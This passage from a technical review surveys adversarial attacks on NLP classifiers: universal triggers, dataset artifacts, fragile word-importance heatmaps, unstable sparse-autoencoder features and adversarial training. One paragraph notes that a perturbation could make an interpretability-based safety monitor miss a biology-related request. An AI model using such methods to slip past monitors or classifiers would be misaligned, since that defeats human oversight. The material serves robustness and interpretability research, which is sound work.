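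The decomposable attention model labeled 99.43% of the entailed hypotheses as contradictions when "nobody" was added to the front of each. Some of these labels may be correct, since a reader trying to make sense of "Nobody some men are playing a sport" may well take it as a denial. Wallace and colleagues do not report asking people to label the altered pairs.

The training data provide better evidence that the models rely on an artifact. Wallace and colleagues measured how strongly each word goes with each label using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

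PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ].

The numerator is how often the word and label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would do so if they were unrelated. Suppose a word appears in 1% of hypotheses and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions. If the word and the label were unrelated, they would occur together in 0.33% of hypotheses and the PMI would be 0. If they occur together in 0.9%, the ratio is 2.7 and the PMI is about 1. The researchers also added 100 to each count so that a word seen once or twice could not get an extreme score.

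"Nobody" had the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) with contradiction of any word in the dataset. All ten listed contradiction triggers, including "sleeping", "cats" and "aliens", were above the 97th percentile. Eight of the ten neutral triggers were above the 98th.

The researchers then reversed the test by choosing words with very high PMI for contradiction, without a search, and putting them in front of entailed hypotheses. The decomposable attention model's accuracy fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". The result for "tv" is especially informative because the word doesn't negate anything. It is presumably associated with contradiction because saying that people are watching television is an easy way to contradict a caption about them doing something else. The researchers used word counts from the training data to predict how the model would fail, which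 is much stronger evidence of what it had learned than a list of successful attacks.

The attack's failures are also informative. Triggers rarely turned another label into entailment, and accuracy on contradictions fell by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't exploit that shortcut because it adds the same words whatever the premise contains, and other attacks are likewise limited to exposing shortcuts that their edits can exploit.

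### Why triggers work on question answering

Wallace and colleagues attacked BiDAF, a question-answering network from before BERT, by adding a trigger to the start of SQuAD passages. Each trigger contained a false answer, such as "new york" for "where" questions. They fixed the answer and searched for the words around it. They counted an attack as successful only if the model returned exactly the planted answer.

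To find out whether dataset artifacts were again responsible, the researchers computed the PMI between each type of question and the four words on either side of the correct answer. "Because" had the highest PMI of the words before answers to "why" questions, and it also appears in the "why" trigger found by the search. Other trigger words had no such link. "How", for example, is in the "who" trigger but never occurs within four words before the answer to a "who" question. The researchers also built triggers from random selections of high-PMI words and kept the best of 20 for each question type. The table shows how often each version succeeded against BiDAF, in percent.

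| Question | False answer alone | With high-PMI words | With words from the search | Same, question cut to its question word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| who | 13.8 | 25.5 | 48.3 | 100 |
| when | 28.6 | 29.1 | 44.0 | 100 |
| where | 16.9 | 19.9 | 46.7 | 100 |
| why | 0.6 | 0.0 | 31.6 | 96.0 |

High-PMI words helped noticeably for "who" questions and hardly at all for the rest, so word associations explain only part of the attack's success. When the researchers cut each question down to "who?", "when?" or "where?", the model chose the planted answer every time (last column). This suggests that the model also selects answers by their type and the words around them, both of which the trigger provides. The particular answer matters much less, since swapping "new york" for "los angeles" without changing the surrounding words still gave a success rate of 49.2%.

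The 100% figure, however, shows which candidate the model picks when given only the question type. Choosing New York isn't really an error here, because "Where?" has no single correct answer. With the full question, the attack failed more than half the time, so the remaining words must have had some influence on the model.

The SQuAD triggers also carried over to other models less reliably than the SNLI ones. The "who" trigger succeeded 48.3% of the time on BiDAF but only 4.2% on a version with ELMo vectors, while the "why" trigger did better on that version, at 49.7%. Any model trained on a dataset can learn its artifacts, but a trigger that depends on more than artifacts may partly reflect the particular network it came from.

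### Does the model really use the rule?

If "nobody" flips nearly every prediction, the model may be following a rule, roughly "negation means contradiction". Adversarial inputs can help narrow down such a rule. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) gives the example of a model that seems to detect the word "dog", where an input with "DOG" in capitals is needed to show whether case matters. But even a model that fits a rule on every adversarial input may be using a different one. A model that seems to follow the rule "contains the word lizard" could be following "contains lizard or zyrpluk", and researchers wouldn't notice unless a test included that made-up word.

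In practice, patterns in text also occur together. Hypotheses with a negation may also be shorter, or share fewer words with the premise, and the model may be responding to that instead. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) try to separate three claims: that a pattern predicts a label in the data, that a model errs in the pattern's direction, and that the pattern causes those predictions. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, on MNLI, an inference dataset with more varied text than SNLI.

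Their program works in stages:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that a computer can run on any text. This gave 625 candidates.
2. After removing duplicates and faulty code, the program keeps patterns that are statistically associated with a label and remain so on held-out data. The ten highest-scoring ones go forward.
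3. A screening test looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. If the model gives the associated label more often there than when the pattern is absent, the pattern passes.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the label.
5. The program compares the model's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. It counts the pattern as causally used if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

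Ravuru and Srivastava call these edits counterfactuals, although the edits preserve the correct label, while those of Kaushik and colleagues change it. In one example, the premise describes temples in Nepal built as pagodas, and the hypothesis says they can't be built that way because "no one knows this construction style". The edited hypothesis calls the style "unknown" instead, which removes the word "no" but still contradicts the premise.

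All ten patterns passed the screening on both models. The causal test confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The largest effects came from word overlap, which supports the suspicion Wallace and colleagues could not test with triggers. Removing an overlap of more than two words lowered the probability of entailment by 15.0 points. Removing negations from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.9 points.

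Ravuru and Srivastava emphasize a pattern that failed on both models, a premise with a word like "always" or "every" and a hypothesis with one like "never" or "no". It had the highest odds ratio of the ten patterns, with the odds of a contradiction about ten times as high when the pattern was present as when it was absent. They conclude that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That may be true, but this pattern is weak evidence for it. The test had only 27 pairs of texts, and the average drop of 7.4 points was larger than for two patterns that did pass on BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava themselves estimate that a test this small had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size.

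Comparing BERT with RoBERTa provides a better case. One pattern combines a common word like "there" or "is" in the premise with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis, and its odds ratio was 5.39. Removing it from 78 examples clearly lowered BERT's probability of contradiction but barely changed RoBERTa's. Both models had learned from the same data, so a researcher could not have determined from the association alone which of them used it.

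The edits could introduce error. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted inference edits and found that 45 strictly preserved the label. The other five were borderline, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If a tenth of the edits weakened a contradiction, and the model's output correctly dropped by 70 points each time, the average drop would be 7 points even if the model used no shortcut. This can't easily explain the patterns that only BERT used, since the same edits had little effect on RoBERTa. It could account for some of the effect of negation, which appeared in both models. When patterns occur together, the program also removes them in one edit, so each measured drop is an upper limit on what a single pattern contributes.

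Even so, 7.9 points is much smaller than the near-total collapse that "nobody" caused. The two results come from different models and datasets, and they also measure different things. A trigger search looks for the word with the most extreme effect and adds it where it doesn't belong. Removing a pattern from existing sentences measures how much the model depends on it in ordinary text. A negation can therefore fool a model very easily even if the model usually relies on other cues.

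A pattern that a model uses isn't necessarily a fault. Ravuru and Srivastava also tested models that detect toxic comments. Removing religious keywords lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points, which is a clear sign of a bad shortcut. Removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67 points, but insults are part of what makes a comment toxic. The causal test doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a person has to decide which patterns are relevant to the task.

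The test found nothing on film reviews, where none of the 13 patterns with enough examples to test passed. The patterns were lists of words like "excellent" or "terrible", all strongly associated with a label, and removing them moved BERT's predictions by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because sentiment words are central to the task. An edit that removes "excellent" but keeps the review positive usually has to express the praise another way, and the model evidently recognized that wording too.

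## Can adversarial inputs show that a word-importance explanation is wrong?

Researchers often display feature attributions as a heatmap, which colours each word according to its score. They have tested these heatmaps with altered inputs in two ways. One is to delete the low-scoring words and check whether the remaining words could justify the answer. The other is to swap a few words for synonyms and check whether the heatmap stays roughly the same. Heatmaps often do badly on both tests, but it is hard to tell whether the explanation is wrong or the model really does behave that erratically.

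### Four ways to score words

Leave-one-out deletes one word at a time and records how far the probability of the predicted label falls. If f(y|x) is the probability of label y for text x, and x₋ᵢ is the text without word i, then

scoreᵢ = f(y|x) − f(y|x₋ᵢ).

Suppose a sentiment model gives "not bad" a 0.7 probability of being positive, "bad" alone 0.1 and "not" alone 0.4. If a word's score is how much the probability falls when that word is removed, "not" scores 0.6 and "bad" scores 0.3. Both words count as evidence for a positive review because each one raises the probability when added to the other.

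Scoring each word by deleting it takes n extra runs of the model for a text of n words. The input gradient method estimates all the scores at once, using the same approximation as HotFlip. If deleting a word amounts to replacing its vector e with zeros, the probability falls by about g · e, where g is the gradient of the probability with respect to that vector.

This estimate can be far too low when the model is already confident. Take a model with a single input x and the output 1/(1 + e^(−x)). At x = 5 the output is 0.993 and the slope is only 0.0066, so the slope times the input is 0.03. Yet setting x to zero would lower the output to 0.5. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline b, often all zeros, to the actual input:

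scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here xᵢ is one entry of a word's vector, and the word's score is the sum over its entries. In the example, the score is 0.493, exactly the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

LIME needs no gradients. It makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula that predicts the probability from the words present. The formula's weights are the scores. If the model above gives an empty text a probability of 0.5, a plain fit to the four versions of "not bad" gives "not" a weight of 0.25 and "bad" a weight of −0.05. Leave-one-out gave "bad" a clearly positive score for the same model. Both calculations are correct because the two methods measure different things.

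### Deleting the words that seem not to matter

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested importance scores with a procedure they call input reduction. It computes the input-gradient score of every word, deletes the word with the lowest score, and repeats as long as the prediction stays the same. In question answering, it deletes words only from the question, and the model must keep returning exactly the same answer.

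In one SQuAD passage, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practiced at Stanford University. The model correctly answered "Stanford University" to every question in the table. The last two columns give the model's confidence in where the answer starts and ends.

| Question | Next word deleted | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | Broncos | 0.90 | 0.89 |
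| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | the | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | for | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | Bowl | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | the | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | Where | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The first word removed was the only one that distinguished the two teams. Without it, a reader could not have known which answer to give, but the model's confidence barely changed until "Where" was removed.

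To find the shortest possible inputs, Feng and colleagues added a beam search that considers up to five low-scoring words at each step. This search reduced SQuAD questions to 2.27 words on average, SNLI hypotheses to 1.50, and questions about pictures to 2.30. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

People struggled to understand the reduced inputs. The researchers took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly and showed the original and reduced versions to different groups of paid workers. Human F1 on SQuAD fell from 80.58 to 31.72, and accuracy on picture questions fell from 76.11% to 40.60%. Asked to choose between a reduced SQuAD question and one shortened by deleting words at random, workers picked the reduced question only 53.70% of the time.

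### Why the model keeps its answer

Feng and colleagues give two explanations, the first of which is overconfidence. Training rewards a model for assigning high probability to the correct answer on proper text, but doesn't train it to give low confidence on a broken question. The effect also appeared in copies of the model saved early in training, so it doesn't come only from training for too long.

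Dataset artifacts probably contribute too, although the researchers consider them less important. When they ran 150 reduced hypotheses made for one inference network through a network with a different design, the second network gave the same prediction 81.3% of the time. Such high agreement is easier to explain if both networks learned from SNLI that certain single words go with certain labels than if each reacted to nonsense in its own arbitrary way.

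The second explanation is that deleting a word can sharply change the heatmap itself. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, deleting one other word moved "advertisement" from most important to least important. Low scores therefore can't be added up to predict the effect of deleting several words together. If a review calls a film both "great" and "wonderful", deleting either word may change little, so both get low leave-one-out scores, but deleting both could change the prediction.

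*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a geometric reason why a gradient-based heatmap can change sharply when the output barely does. Many networks compute a function made of linear pieces, so the slope is constant within each piece and jumps at the boundary. Suppose the output rises with slope 2 until it reaches 2 at x = 1, then falls with slope −1. Moving x from 0.99 to 1.01 changes the output only from 1.98 to 1.99, but the gradient changes from 2 to −1. A heatmap based on that gradient would switch from showing x as supporting the prediction to showing it as opposing the prediction.

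Feng and colleagues then tried to make the models less confident about reduced inputs. They used entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. With three labels, the probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of about 0.11, while three equal probabilities have the maximum of 1.10. The researchers fine-tuned each model to maximize

Σ log f(y|x) + λ Σ H(f(·|x̃)),

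where the first sum covers ordinary training examples, the second covers reduced inputs x̃, H is the entropy, and λ sets how much the second part counts. This resembles adversarial training, but the goal is uncertainty on inputs that no longer have a clear answer rather than the right answer on inputs that do.

After the fine-tuning, reduced SQuAD questions averaged 4.97 words instead of 2.27, and accuracy on ordinary questions went from 77.41% to 78.03%. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on?". Human F1 on the reduced questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs of the same length had no such effect, so the effect depended on which words were missing.

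The gains were smaller elsewhere. The average reduced hypothesis grew only from 1.50 to 2.20 words, and human accuracy on the neutral ones fell slightly. Even on SQuAD, people did far worse on the reduced questions than on the full ones. The model had become less confident on the kind of input that the researchers generated for it, and they used the same procedure to generate the test inputs.

### Changing the heatmap without changing the prediction

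An attacker can also target the explanation directly. Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) adapted TextFooler's search to do this in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*. Their program, ExplainFooler, replaces important words with similar ones and applies much the same filters as TextFooler. However, it rejects any swap that changes the prediction and keeps the remaining swap that changes the heatmap most.

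The researchers compared the word-importance rankings before and after the attack using a correlation that is 1 when the two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, with integrated gradients as the explanation and at most 10% of the words changed, the average correlation was 0.65 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and 0.64 for RoBERTa. With 40% to 50% of the words changed, it was 0.31 for DistilBERT and 0.42 for RoBERTa. LIME's rankings also shifted, and an adversarially trained BERT was vulnerable too.

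These figures overstate the attack's effect, because almost any edit changes the ranking somewhat. When Sinha and colleagues chose at random from the permitted swaps and changed at most 10% of the words, the correlation still fell to 0.80 for DistilBERT and 0.81 for RoBERTa, which is more than half of the total drop.

In *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (2022), Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues compared four kinds of edit on 872 film-review sentences, again with RoBERTa and integrated gradients. They counted an attack as successful if the prediction stayed the same and the cosine similarity between the word-importance scores before and after the edit fell below a threshold.

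| Edit | Words changed on average | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 1.8 | 86.0% |
| Synonym | 1.6 | 67.1% |
| Different form of the same word | 2.0 | 39.5% |
| Deletion | 3.0 | 32.1% |

Misspelling is the weakest evidence against the explanation, although it looks like the strongest attack. The program misspelled the word with the highest score, turning "astounding" into "astoumding", for example. If the model no longer recognizes the word and relies on others instead, an accurate heatmap should change. Atmakuri and colleagues themselves suggest that the score moves to the other words for this reason.

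The broadest test, *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022), covered five datasets and six network designs. Its black-box attack uses only the model's outputs and the explanations. It first finds the words whose removal would change the heatmap most, then tries up to 15 similar words in place of each. The paper tested the attack on integrated gradients, plain gradient heatmaps and attention weights (the numbers that determine how much a network draws on each word when it processes the others). For every model and explanation method, the attack weakened the correlation between word scores before and after the edits. Edits made for one model also disturbed the explanations of others, though less than edits made for those models.

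In one example, a news item about an American air base in Romania, the correlation fell to −0.07 while the probability of the label "World" fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. However, one of the edits replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton", which is not a synonym.

### A faulty explanation or an erratic model?

Ivankay and colleagues conclude that the explanations are unfaithful, meaning they don't reflect how the model reaches its predictions. They assume that a faithful method should give nearly the same explanation for two texts that mean nearly the same and get the same prediction.

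Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, reject the assumption that a model processes two similar texts in the same way if it gives them the same label. Ordinary adversarial examples show that a model can process similar texts very differently. Requiring the same label does little to rule this out, since a model that chose between two labels at random would keep its label half the time. The heatmap may therefore have changed because the model's processing changed, rather than because the explanation is wrong.

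One of Sinha and colleagues' examples supports this objection. Their program turned "a sometimes tedious film" into "a occasionally exasperating flick", and DistilBERT still classified it as negative. But its confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.57, so the model had not processed the two sentences in the same way. The RoBERTa results are stronger evidence against the explanations, because the model's average confidence stayed at 0.98 through four word swaps while its heatmaps changed a good deal. Even then, the model could have reached the same confidence by relying on different words.

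Tang, Chen and Ji tried to separate the two causes in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy* (2022). They added random noise either to the word vectors, which affects the model, or only to the output probabilities that LIME and two related methods receive. Only the noise in the word vectors changed the word rankings. They infer that the model is the main source of the instability.

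The formula in the paper may guarantee the second result, though. It adds one noise value εₖ to the probability pₖ of each label k and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives (pₖ + εₖ) / (1 + Σε). If the same noise values apply to every shortened copy of a text, they shift and scale a label's probability in the same way for every copy. A linear fit then gives the same ranking of words as long as the divisor is positive, so such a test couldn't reveal an unstable explanation method.

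A heatmap can look strange and still describe the model accurately, as the Broncos question shows. Leave-one-out would not highlight "Broncos", and Feng and colleagues regard this as a failure of the model rather than the method, because the model ignored the word. Ju and colleagues found similar neglect in a BERT model that answered multiple-choice questions about passages. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model kept its original answer 64.0% of the time. A heatmap that highlighted the question, as a person would expect, might therefore be less accurate than one that did not.

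Tests that leave the text unchanged give better evidence against some explanation methods. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of their final layers and agreed on most predictions. They also made a third version whose final layers were untrained. A method that explains what a classifier has learned should produce similar heatmaps for the two trained versions and a different one for the untrained version.

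The researchers measured the overlap between the top quarter of words in each heatmap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across the two. For plain gradients, the overlap averaged 68% between the two trained versions and 69% between a trained and an untrained one. For integrated gradients, the figures were 56% and 50%. The heatmaps from both methods evidently depended very little on what the final layers had learned. SHAP, a method that resembles LIME, did much better, with 65% and 29%.

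SHAP and LIME have a different weakness. They run the model on texts with words missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes how researchers trained a model to discriminate on realistic inputs but not on the unnatural ones that these methods generate. The explanations showed no discrimination, so they were wrong about the realistic inputs, which are the ones that matter. The researchers knew this because they had built the model to discriminate.

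### Why removal tests don't settle the matter

Many researchers test explanations by deleting or masking the words with the highest scores. If the prediction changes quickly, they consider the explanation faithful. Ju and colleagues point out that this test is itself an attribution method, because removing a single word and recording the change is leave-one-out. The test therefore favours explanations that are computed the same way.

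They demonstrated this with three methods applied to one BERT model. Leave-one-out deletes a word, Marg replaces it with words that BERT considers likely, and HEDGE covers the rest of the sentence with padding. When they deleted the top 20% of words, the predicted label's probability fell most for leave-one-out, by 0.541, compared with 0.477 for Marg and 0.466 for HEDGE. When they replaced words instead, Marg ranked first. HEDGE ranked last in both tests but first in a test they designed that used padding.

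Removal tests are even less reliable for comparing models. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) masked words in order of their integrated-gradients scores until the prediction changed. A model's fidelity score is 100 minus the average percentage of words they had to mask. When the models classified Wikipedia comments as toxic or non-toxic, BERT scored 30.4 and RoBERTa 11.8, although they performed the task about equally well. Some researchers had taken gaps like this as a sign that RoBERTa is harder to interpret.

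The gap arose because RoBERTa kept the same prediction on 86% of the comments however many words were missing, while BERT did so on 9%. About 91% of the comments were harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. RoBERTa was therefore usually right to keep its prediction, but this counted against it in the score. By the same reasoning, masking a word is a crude adversarial attack whenever it leaves the correct label unchanged.

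Masking also produces texts unlike anything in the training data, and the results are unpredictable. For a film review containing "The beautiful images and solemn words", masking the three most important words lowered the probability of a positive label from 99.1% to 71.7%. Masking two more words raised it to 94.8%.

Crothers and colleagues then trained 32 models on adversarial examples, one for each combination of two architectures, four datasets and four attacks. They conclude that this training has no consistent effect on fidelity, in contrast to earlier small-scale findings that it raises the score. On unaltered text, however, the results differed by dataset. Every score stayed within four points of the original on film reviews and tweets about climate change, but every score rose on the two datasets of online comments, in one case from 5.0 to 86.9. A higher score there means that masking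 fewer words was enough to change the prediction, which may well be a defect where most comments are harmless.

### The same dispute inside the model

More recent explanations describe a model's internal features instead of its input words. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train an interpretable network to replace part of the model. One kind, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs the model's internal values at one layer from a small number of active features, each with a label such as "mold growth". Another kind, the transcoder, imitates the computation of part of a layer.

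In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) asked whether the same features stay active when a sentence is paraphrased. They tested five open models with three levels of paraphrase. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a WordNet synonym, a medium one replaces every content word before the word under study, and for a major one a language model rewrites the sentence. The table shows the Jaccard index for the sparse autoencoders' 20 most active features, averaged over layers.

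| Model | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

A value of 0.37 means the two lists of 20 share about 11 features, and 0.13 means they share about five. The drops of 73% and 95% that Ladner and Althoff emphasize come from the worst layer of GPT-2, the oldest model in the test.

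The table also describes points found by a search inside the model, not actual paraphrases. The researchers ran paraphrases through the model, drew a box around the resulting internal values, and searched the box for the point that changed the features most. Like an embedding-space perturbation, that point need not match any real sentence. Their main example is a question about how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment. Replacing "someone" with "somebody" is one of the swaps that define the box, and the search found a point where all four biology-related features dropped out of the top eight. A safety monitor that relied on those features would have missed the biological meaning at that point, but the researchers did not show that any reworded sentence has this effect. Some of the synonyms may also be wrong, since Chiang and Lee found that WordNet often supplies the wrong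 sense of a word.

Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that the features may change because the model itself reacts differently to the paraphrase. Unlike researchers who study heatmaps, they can partly check this, because a replacement network has a known target: the model's own values. They computed a guaranteed upper limit on how far the network's output could differ from those values anywhere in the box. At one layer of GPT-2, retraining the sparse autoencoder with this limit as part of the loss lowered the limit by about 90%.

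The features were still unstable. The researchers could guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 would stay active, though their method of proof is cautious, so the true number may be higher. They attribute the remaining instability to the underlying model, which changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the minor paraphrases.

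## How are text models trained on adversarial examples?

Adversarial training alternates between an attack that raises the loss and training steps that bring it back down. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put both into one objective:

min over θ of E over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input, y for its correct answer, L for the loss, and S for the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner part of the formula is an attack that finds, for each training example, the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training on the changed examples, which chooses the weights that minimize the average of this worst-case loss.

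If the worst-case loss on an example is small enough, no permitted change can fool the model on it. But a real attack finds a bad change with no guarantee that it is the worst one. For images, Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that this limitation matters little. They restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures, and the final losses for each picture were similar. There is less reason for confidence with text, because an attack tries only a tiny fraction of the possible edits.

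### Training on altered texts

One family of methods uses input-space perturbations, so the model trains on real text. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, describe a typical procedure, which they call A2T ("attacking to training"):

1. Train the model on the original data for one epoch (one pass through the data).
2. Shuffle the data and attack the current model, one text after another, until the successful adversarial examples amount to 20% of the training set.
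3. Add them to the original data with their original labels, and train for another epoch.
4. Discard them, attack the updated model, and repeat. Yoo and Qi did three such rounds.

The attack has to be repeated because the retrained model has weaknesses of its own. After this training, BERT correctly classified 94% of the film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool an ordinary BERT. But when Yoo and Qi ran TextFooler again on the retrained model, it still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 85% before the training. Testing a model on old adversarial examples can therefore make it look much more robust than it is.

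Searching for new examples in every round is slow. TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 long film reviews. Yoo and Qi cut this to 5,988 seconds by ranking the words with a single gradient instead of deleting them one at a time, and by using a smaller network to check that the sentence keeps its meaning. At those speeds, attacking 4,000 reviews, a fifth of their training set, takes about 19 hours with TextFooler and just under 7 with the faster attack. Many attacks fail, so a round needs more than 4,000 attempts. But the added time depends heavily on the attack and the data. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) reports that adversarial training took only about 25% to 40% longer than ordinary training.

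The table shows the success rates (%) of four attacks against BERT before and after A2T training. Before this training, the A2T attack succeeds less often than the others because its constraints on edits are stricter.

| Attack | Long film reviews | Short film reviews | Inference (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
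| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 76.7 → 75.9 |

Yoo and Qi emphasize that adversarial training also helps against attacks it didn't use. This benefit is clear on long reviews, but on short reviews and inference, most of the improvements are only a point or two, which could be chance in a test of 1,000 texts. Some of the benefit comes from having more varied data. When the researchers added back-translated reviews instead of adversarial ones, the A2T attack's success rate on long reviews fell from 42.9% to 33.1%.

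Studies report mixed effects on accuracy on unaltered text. A2T raised BERT's accuracy slightly on three sentiment datasets, for example from 93.97% to 94.49% on long film reviews, and lowered it slightly on SNLI. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) also generated new examples in every epoch, but accuracy on long film reviews gradually fell. The Arabic models lost roughly 1% to 2%.

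### When the old label is wrong

The third step of the procedure assumes that the edit did not change the correct answer. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on text classifiers, includes a negative text in which an attack changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic". Training on this text with its original label would teach the model that "enthusiastic" is a criticism.

A comparison by Yoo and Qi suggests how much harm label-changing substitutes do in training. They trained a second set of models with the same attack but used a masked language model to supply the substitutes. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that such substitutes often change how readers label a text. BERT's clean accuracy fell on all four datasets, from 90.29% to 87.87% on SNLI and from 85.40% to 83.80% on short film reviews.

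However, these models looked robust by the usual measure. On SNLI, the attack they had trained on succeeded 37.1% of the time instead of 77.9%. But if many of the attack's edits change the correct answer, a model that keeps the old label is wrong and still counts as having resisted the attack. Yoo and Qi call this being falsely robust. A lower success rate is therefore evidence of robustness only if someone has checked that the original labels are still correct after the edits.

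### Training on altered word vectors

The other family leaves the text alone and shifts the vectors that stand for its words. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, introduced this for text. They join the vectors of all the words in a text into one long vector and compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to it. The perturbation is

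r = ε · g / ‖g‖,

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and ε is the chosen radius, the length of the perturbation. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the radius is 0.5. The perturbation is then (0.3, 0.4), and the estimated increase in the loss is 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5. No other change of that length has a larger estimated effect. The change (0.4, −0.3) is just as long, but it lies at right angles to the gradient and has an estimated effect of zero.

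The program adds the perturbation r to the vectors, computes the loss again with the original label, and trains the model on the sum of the ordinary and adversarial losses. This avoids the slow search through possible words, so the program can create a new perturbation at every training step instead of once per epoch.

Adding random noise is even simpler, but it helps much less. In Miyato and colleagues' experiment on film reviews, random noise lowered the error rate from 7.39% to 7.20%, while adversarial perturbations lowered it to 6.21%. The reviews average 239 words, with 256 numbers per word, or about 61,000 numbers per review. In a space with that many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the gradient, and its estimated effect on the loss is typically about 0.4% of the gradient direction's.

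The model could defeat the purpose of this training by learning word vectors so large that a shift of fixed length no longer matters. Miyato and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the vectors to a fixed average and spread.

The method was intended to improve accuracy on ordinary text by discouraging the model from changing its answer abruptly between nearby points. It was not meant as a defence, since an attacker cannot enter a shifted vector as text. Training this way also helped separate words that occur in similar sentences but mean different things. For example, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good" without adversarial training, but the nineteenth with it.

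A single step uses only the gradient at the starting point, but the gradient may change along the way. Projected gradient descent, the attack that Mądry and colleagues used, takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each. If a step goes outside the permitted region, the program moves the result back to the nearest permitted point. For example, with the same radius of 0.5, a step length of 0.3 and a gradient of (3, 4), the first step leads to (0.18, 0.24). If the gradient there is (4, 3), the second step leads to (0.42, 0.42), which has length 0.59. The program shrinks this to (0.35, 0.35) to bring the length back to 0.5. (For images, Mądry and colleagues limited the change to each pixel rather than the overall length.) Every extra step requires another forward and backward pass, so developers of large language models often take only one.

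### Training without labels

Miyato and colleagues also used virtual adversarial training, which penalizes any change in the model's output, whether or not the output was correct. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities before the perturbation, p, and after it, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) ).

If a perturbation moves a review from 90% positive and 10% negative to 60% and 40%, the penalty is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so the model can also train on unlabelled texts. At the original input, the penalty is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and can't be used to find the perturbation. The program therefore adds a tiny random vector first and computes the gradient from there.

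With 50,000 unlabelled film reviews added to the labelled ones, virtual adversarial training reduced the error rate to 5.91%, compared with 6.21% for the version that needs labels. But a model can satisfy this penalty by being consistently wrong. Miyato and colleagues also tested the method on short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, using fewer than 10,000 labelled sentences and almost 8 million unlabelled Amazon reviews. There, virtual adversarial training alone raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%. They suspect that the penalty on unlabelled texts outweighed the loss on labelled ones, so the model learned to make stable predictions even when they were wrong. Using both kinds of adversarial training lowered the error rate to 16.6%.

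### Perturbations that can be read as words

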